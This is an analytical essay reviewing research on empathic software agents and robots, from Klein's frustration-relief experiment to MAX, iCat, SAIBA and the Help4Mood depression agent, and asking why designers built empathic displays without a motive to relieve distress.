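Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, tested a text-only program meant to help people recover from frustration. Seventy people tried out a web-based adventure game for five minutes, with a chance of winning $100. For half of them, the character on the screen sometimes froze while the clock kept running, as if the connection were slow. These players reported significantly more frustration than the others (F(1, 64) = 4.54, p < 0.05).

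The computer then gave each player one of three questionnaires. The first asked closed questions that gave players no chance to mention delays or feelings. The second let players describe the problem and how they felt, but the computer did not respond. The third asked mostly the same questions, and the computer did respond. It told a frustrated player, "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game", and asked whether that was right. It then expressed more or less empathy depending on the player's answer, and apologised for its part in the "crummy experience". All three questionnaires used friendly language and took about the same time.

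Everyone then played a version of the game without delays. They had to play for at least three minutes and could continue for up to twenty. Klein and colleagues had made the game boring and offered no incentive to keep playing. People who had received the sympathetic replies played significantly longer than those whose feelings the computer had ignored (t(45) = 2.63, p < 0.01) and those who had only been able to vent (t(44) = 3.97, p < 0.01). Venting without a reply made no significant difference.

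Klein and colleagues concluded that the program had relieved frustration. However, sympathetic replies also led to longer play among people who had experienced no delays, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. If sympathy worked by relieving frustration, you would expect it to have more effect on people who were more frustrated. The sympathy may simply have made people like the computer more.

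Longer play is also a doubtful measure of relief. A person who plays a boring game for another ten minutes has helped whoever wants the game played, but may be no better off. Klein and colleagues saw some of this danger, and in a longer paper on the experiment they discussed how others might misuse such a program.

The experimenters removed the delays for everybody, so the groups differed only in the computer's earlier questions and replies. The program had no control over the delays. As next steps, Klein and colleagues proposed having the system recognise frustration and testing variations on its replies, for example to see whether it needed both empathy and sympathy.

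Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005), in *Computers that care*, studied how an agent's emotions affect people psychologically. Their agent, a picture of a human face, played blackjack alongside the user against an unseen dealer and showed emotions through its expression and written remarks. One version reacted to its own results and the other to the user's. According to Paiva and colleagues, people found the version that reacted to the user's results more likable, trustworthy and caring.

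The comparison was about whose wins and losses the agent reacted to, not how it played. Helpfulness would have been hard to compare in blackjack anyway. Each player competes with the dealer, so an agent that showed concern for another player could do little to improve that player's hand.

In the card game Skip-Bo, by contrast, the agent was the user's opponent. Christian Becker and colleagues, including Prendinger and Ishizuka, had MAX play it against people in 2005, using the Empathic Companion's method to estimate their emotions. They compared four versions of MAX:

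| Version | What MAX displayed |
|---|---|
| Non-emotional | no emotions |
| Self-centred | emotions about his own moves |
| Negative empathic | his own emotions, and emotions that did not match the user's |
| Positive empathic | his own emotions, and emotions that matched the user's |

Paiva and colleagues report that MAX's empathic displays were arousing and stressful. The experimenters themselves say that people found MAX's lack of negative emotions stressful and irritating. The two accounts are compatible if a positively empathic MAX seemed unnaturally nice for an opponent. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, add that users found it unusual for MAX to cheer when they won, and that users' negative emotions decreased when it responded to their frustration with a calming gesture.

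As Paiva and colleagues describe them, all four versions of MAX chose cards the same way. He could have held back a damaging card when his opponent was upset, much as the iCat deliberately played weak chess moves. But a good experiment on displays keeps the agent's goals the same across versions, because if MAX had also played more gently in the empathic version, the experimenters couldn't have told whether people were reacting to his face or to an easier game.

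Many researchers did not need an agent with goals of its own. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls an agent that participants believe is acting by itself. Paiva and colleagues say that researchers used this method widely, mainly to study how empathic agents affect people. Other researchers showed people recordings. Henriette Cramer's group had people watch a four-minute video of an actor playing a cooperative game with an iCat whose empathy was either accurate or unsuited to the situation. Inaccurate empathy lowered trust, but the viewers had never played with the robot themselves.

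### How the aims affected the designs

Definitions and questionnaires also focus on appearances. *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, a 2022 review, goes furthest, defining a robot's empathy as recognising a person's emotions, thoughts and situation and responding "with the purpose of eliciting a positive perception", such as liking or trust. A robot that people liked would achieve this purpose even if it left them just as miserable. The review also excluded elements of human empathy that its authors thought had little value for interaction with robots.

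Paiva and colleagues say that evaluations strongly influence what researchers develop next. They also say that researchers have to measure perceived empathy, because they can't use a questionnaire to ask a robot about its own feelings. An EU-funded project developed a questionnaire for this, for robots used in learning. Its fourteen statements include "I would describe <ROBOT-NAME> as a pretty soft-hearted robot". Others are about whether the robot felt sorry for the user or tried to see things from their point of view. None is about whether the robot did anything useful or whether the user felt better afterwards, so a team that wanted a higher score would have good reason to work on the robot's face and wording.

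Commercial interests were probably another reason. *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans* attributes much of the interest in emotion models to applications such as training, health, marketing and entertainment. In their 2021 chapter, Paiva and colleagues explain that positive feelings towards a device can increase satisfaction and long-term engagement, which can help it succeed commercially. They also argue that agents should be prosocial as well as social, so by then some leading researchers wanted more than a likable display.

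This explanation also fits some of the exceptions. Designers of tutors wanted students to learn, and a student's opinion of a tutor can't show whether the student has learned. Two groups built tutors with both learning and emotion in their utility functions. But the explanation doesn't cover Klein's group or the Empathic Companion's designers, who wanted to relieve frustration yet built programs that selected sentences. It also doesn't cover Laura, which was meant to get people to exercise, or Lisetti's counsellor, which was meant to reduce drinking.

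Designers who wanted to help people may have seen no need for an agent that pursued relief because displays of empathy already seemed to work. Klein's group got a significant result with a text program and self-reported frustration. A planner with a model of the user would have taken much more work and might not have kept people playing any longer. This explanation is an inference, since no designer gives it as a reason.

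### Whether the architecture kept emotion away from goals

Another possible explanation is that the software for animated characters connected emotions to behaviour in the wrong place. In the mid-2000s, several laboratories developed a common framework called SAIBA, which stands for situation, agent, intention, behaviour and animation. They wanted to share components instead of each building a whole character. SAIBA divides the production of behaviour into three stages:

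1. Intent planning decides what the character should communicate.
2. Behaviour planning chooses words, gestures, gaze and facial expressions to communicate it.
3. Behaviour realisation turns these choices into synchronised speech and animation.

The stages exchange information in standard formats. The Function Markup Language describes what the character means to communicate, without specifying any movements, and the Behavior Markup Language describes the movements. Suppose Ruth's care robot has an animated face and detects that she is crying. Its intent planner selects sympathy as the message to express. Its behaviour planner selects lowered eyebrows, a slower voice and the sentence "I'm sorry you're upset", and its realiser makes the eyebrows move at the right moment.

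Fetching Ruth's medicine does not fit naturally into this sequence because "intent" in SAIBA means an intention to communicate, and fetching medicine isn't a way of communicating something to her. A designer who added empathy to such a system would find a convenient place for a sympathetic expression but would have to build the decision to fetch the medicine elsewhere.

But the SAIBA framework leaves open how an agent arrives at its communicative intentions, so a planner whose goal was to make Ruth feel better could have supplied them. Such a planner could also have controlled the robot's arm through a separate route. At most, SAIBA's division of labour made displays easier to build by providing standard parts for them.

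The dates also count against this explanation. Klein's program, which had no face or body to animate, answered distress with words alone several years before SAIBA. If the framework had been the main obstacle, earlier designers should have connected emotions to goals more often, and there is no sign that they did.

MAX and EMMA are even better evidence, because the same laboratory used one empathy model for both. The designers connected EMMA's empathic emotion to her face and voice, and MAX's to the position of a building block, so they could evidently send the emotion's value to whichever output they wanted.

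Habits of description may have mattered more than any particular framework. Lim and Yalçin describe an architecture in which a controller sits between perception and expression, and write that the key to modelling levels of empathy is "the processing that maps perception to expression". This amounts to output selection. A researcher who starts with a diagram like this can make the controller more sophisticated, but its result will still be an expression. The description appeared in 2026, after most of the systems here, so it can illustrate the habit but not explain their designs.

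### Unreliable detection and few useful actions

Designers had a good practical reason for caution because their programs often could not detect how people felt. Paiva and colleagues wrote in 2017 that recognising emotion in real time was still hard, especially in natural settings, and often not reliable enough for many types of user. Capturing the context was also a problem.

A wrong action usually does more harm than a wrong remark. Suppose Tom is practising for interviews again, and the program can say something kind, end the session or carry on as before. The table uses invented numbers to show how much better or worse off each choice would leave Tom, and the average result at two levels of confidence that he is distressed.

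| Action | If he is distressed | If he is not | Average at 50% | Average at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Say something kind | +2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| End the session | +6 | −8 | −1 | 3.2 |

If there is a 50% chance that Tom is distressed, the kind remark is the best choice. Ending the session is better once the program is more than about 64% sure that he is. Poor detection of distress can therefore explain why sensible designers preferred displays of empathy.

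However, it does not explain why the agent lacked a motive. A program that wanted Tom to feel better would do this calculation itself and choose the kind remark when it was unsure. DT Tutor used probabilities because it couldn't be certain about a student. An agent with few useful actions can also have a motive. Goal-speaker, the imagined robot without an arm, chose its words by their expected effect on Ruth.

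If designers mainly lacked the means, we would expect them to have taken the step where emotions were easy to detect and the agent had many possible actions, and some did. Dias and Paiva's characters were in a game whose program calculated every character's emotions and included the effect of a healing potion, and MAX could work out from a block's position how far his partner had to reach. Paiva and colleagues note that recognising a virtual human's emotions is easier than recognising a real person's.

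But other designers had reliable information about emotions and still used it only for displays of empathy. Laura's users reported how they felt, the players in Klein's experiment rated their own frustration, and EMMA's designers could have passed MAX's emotion to EMMA directly.

The most serious shortage may have been knowledge of how an agent's actions would affect people. The Empathic Companion lacked numbers for how a person would feel after each possible action, and psychological theories rarely supply them. Paiva and colleagues write that most theories lack the detail a program needs, while learning from data takes several experiments and many hours of analysis and produces models that may not transfer to other settings. They also note that designers who use decision theory often have to simplify the problem to make it workable. The iCat robot avoided part of this difficulty by trying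 four kinds of support and learning as it went, but this required meeting the same child repeatedly.

Language-model agents offer a rough test of whether designers held back mainly because they lacked the means, since these agents can now converse freely, make plans and use tools. If that was the reason, empathic designs should now be starting to let a person's distress change what the agent pursues. Lim and Yalçin see less change than that. They write that language models and the older embodied agents both focus on how empathy is expressed, and that many recent systems connect perception directly to behaviour, often only in text. They mostly object that neither kind of system has genuine feelings, which is different from lacking a motive, but the designs they describe still end in a reply.

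*ZenGen* (2026), a technical report on social reasoning, describes a system that gives a language model a representation of people's mental states, along with other aids. The aids improved results in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The inferred mental states can affect the model's reasoning but don't give it a new goal. The report also criticises existing tests of whether models understand other minds, because they rarely check whether an inferred mental state leads to suitable behaviour, such as calming a conflict. The report covers social reasoning in general, so it is weak evidence about empathic agents, and some designers may have gone further without publishing a test. It does suggest that more capable agents don't automatically acquire the missing connection between inferred states and goals, and that researchers still aren't measuring it.

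### A goal that already served the user

Most empathic agents already had a task that was supposed to benefit the user. Laura encouraged exercise, EDAMS carried out email requests, and tutoring programs taught. Their designers may have felt that a separate motive to relieve distress would be redundant, because the program already helped people and empathy only had to make it more pleasant to use.

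Klein and colleagues come close to stating this division of labour, in which the designer fixes problems and the program consoles users who still have them. They write that designers should try to eliminate sources of frustration in advance and also build in behaviours that deal with the frustration that remains. Neither they nor the other designers say that this division is why the program lacked a goal of its own, so the explanation again has to be inferred from what they built.

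In many systems, designers seem to have built the user's good into the task and left empathy to the conversation. This would explain why Laura's caring behaviours were so easy to remove, since her exercise programme was designed for the user's good and the caring was in the conversation. The separation also makes sense to an engineer, because an adviser that always recommends a sensible amount of exercise is easier to test than one whose goals change whenever a user sounds unhappy.

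The arrangement works as long as the fixed goal matches the person's needs. Suppose Tom has signed up for an exercise programme, and on the day he loses his job he tells the adviser that he can't face a walk. The adviser says it is sorry and asks about tomorrow's walk. Walking may well be good for him, so the designer's goal is still reasonable, but help telling his family might do him more good today. The adviser cannot discover this, because Tom's distress can change only what it says about the walk.

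In a competitive game, the agent's goal conflicts with the user's. If designers left out a motive to relieve distress because it was redundant, designers of opponents should have been more inclined to add one. The evidence is mixed. The iCat played weak moves for unhappy children, but MAX kept playing Skip-Bo as usual. MAX's behavior may have been right, since many people would be insulted to learn that their opponent had let them win.

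Designers of programs with one well-defined task probably rarely took the step in large part because it seemed redundant, since help with the task already served the user. This reason is weakest when the user's good has several parts that can conflict. The designers of DT Tutor did not think help with the task was enough, and they made the student's morale one of the program's objectives. They had noticed that a tutor can pursue a goal that benefits a student in a way that makes her miserable.

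### Reasons to hold back

Designers might also have held back deliberately, because an agent that acts on someone's distress can override what that person wants. A student frustrated by a calculus problem may still want to solve it herself, and a tutor that relieved her frustration by giving her the answer would take away that chance. Paiva and colleagues point out that some people prefer emotional support and others practical help. Klein's program asked players whether it had understood their frustration correctly, and a more active agent could likewise ask before acting. The risk of overriding people is a reason to include their wishes in the agent's goal, along with their distress.

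An agent that helps several people may also favour whoever shows the most distress. People feel more for someone who is visibly upset and in front of them, and a robot could easily reproduce this bias. Suppose Ruth is sobbing because she has lost her glasses, and the robot rates her distress at 8 and predicts it can reduce it to 2. In the next room, her neighbour Alan sits quietly with chest pain. The robot rates his distress at 3 and predicts it can reduce it to 1. If it maximises the reduction in detected distress, it looks for the glasses. Residents would also soon learn that sobbing brings the robot faster. An agent that only looks sympathetic can have the same bias but does much less harm, since Alan loses little when it makes a sad face at Ruth.

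Little suggests that these reasons, though good ones for care, explain what designers did. The designers of the systems described here do not say that they considered a motive to relieve distress and rejected it as unfair or paternalistic. Ethical caution should also have made some of them wary of displays of emotion, but they built the displays anyway. Lim and Yalçin note that Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, has strongly opposed machines that put on a show of emotion.

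Lim and Yalçin give two reasons against building robots that authentically feel sorry for people. Such a robot might have to be capable of pain, and creating one would be morally troubling. It would also be driven to reduce its own pain, perhaps by getting rid of the people who cause it. Lim had already worked on the problem, building with Hiroshi Okuno a basic robot that had simple physical states and learned from caregivers' praise, prohibition and comfort. The two objections apply to robots that help because they are suffering. A planner that gives weight to Ruth's state without any discomfort of its own avoids both, though it could still help her in ways she does not want.

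The clearest case of deliberate restraint comes from medicine. *Modelling Therapeutic Empathy in a Virtual Agent to Support the Remote Treatment* (Martínez-Miranda, Bresó and García-Gómez, 2012) describes an agent designed for people with mild to moderate major depression. The agent was part of Help4Mood, an EU-funded system intended to monitor patients at home through their sleep, movement, speech and answers to mood questionnaires. In short daily sessions, the agent would talk to patients and might suggest relaxation or exercise.

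Clinicians on the project wanted the agent to show therapeutic rather than natural empathy, a distinction drawn by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues. In natural empathy, someone comes to feel as another person's situation warrants. In therapeutic empathy, a therapist senses what a client is feeling and communicates that understanding. The therapist also uses training to decide which emotional responses will be useful. An agent that mirrored a depressed patient's despair would be convincing in one sense, but it could harm the patient.

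The planned agent therefore had a component called empathy knowledge. The agent would judge whether an event was desirable from the patient's perspective, given the goals of that day's session. This judgment would produce an emotion, influenced by the agent's agreeable personality. Empathy knowledge would then regulate that emotion, so that the agent took a neutral stance when the patient reported negative moods or thoughts and showed positive emotions otherwise. The regulated emotion and the same clinical knowledge would help select an action, such as suggesting an activity or giving a questionnaire. The agent would then send the task and the emotion to the modules that controlled its words and face.

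This design separates sharing a patient's feelings from wanting to help, which people who worry about overwhelmed helpers tend to conflate. The risk of being overwhelmed is a reason to avoid some kinds of affective empathy, but not a reason to leave out a motive to help. The clinicians had reason to stop the agent from taking on the patient's sadness, and they could do so without making it indifferent to the patient's recovery. A good therapist can stay calm and still want a client to get better.

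It is unclear whether Help4Mood's agent would have had such a motive. Its emotion could affect its choice of task as well as its facial expression, which goes further than EDAMS or EMMA, but its goals came from the treatment session. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues do not say that it predicted how each task would affect the patient, and they had not yet implemented or clinically tested the model.

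One of the system's responses went well beyond a display. If the data suggested that treatment was failing or that the patient might be at risk of suicide, it would urgently alert the clinic so that staff could contact her directly. The designers used a rule to trigger this alert and left treatment decisions to clinicians. With a patient in danger and a program that could easily misread her, that was probably wiser than relying on the agent to work out itself what would make her feel better.
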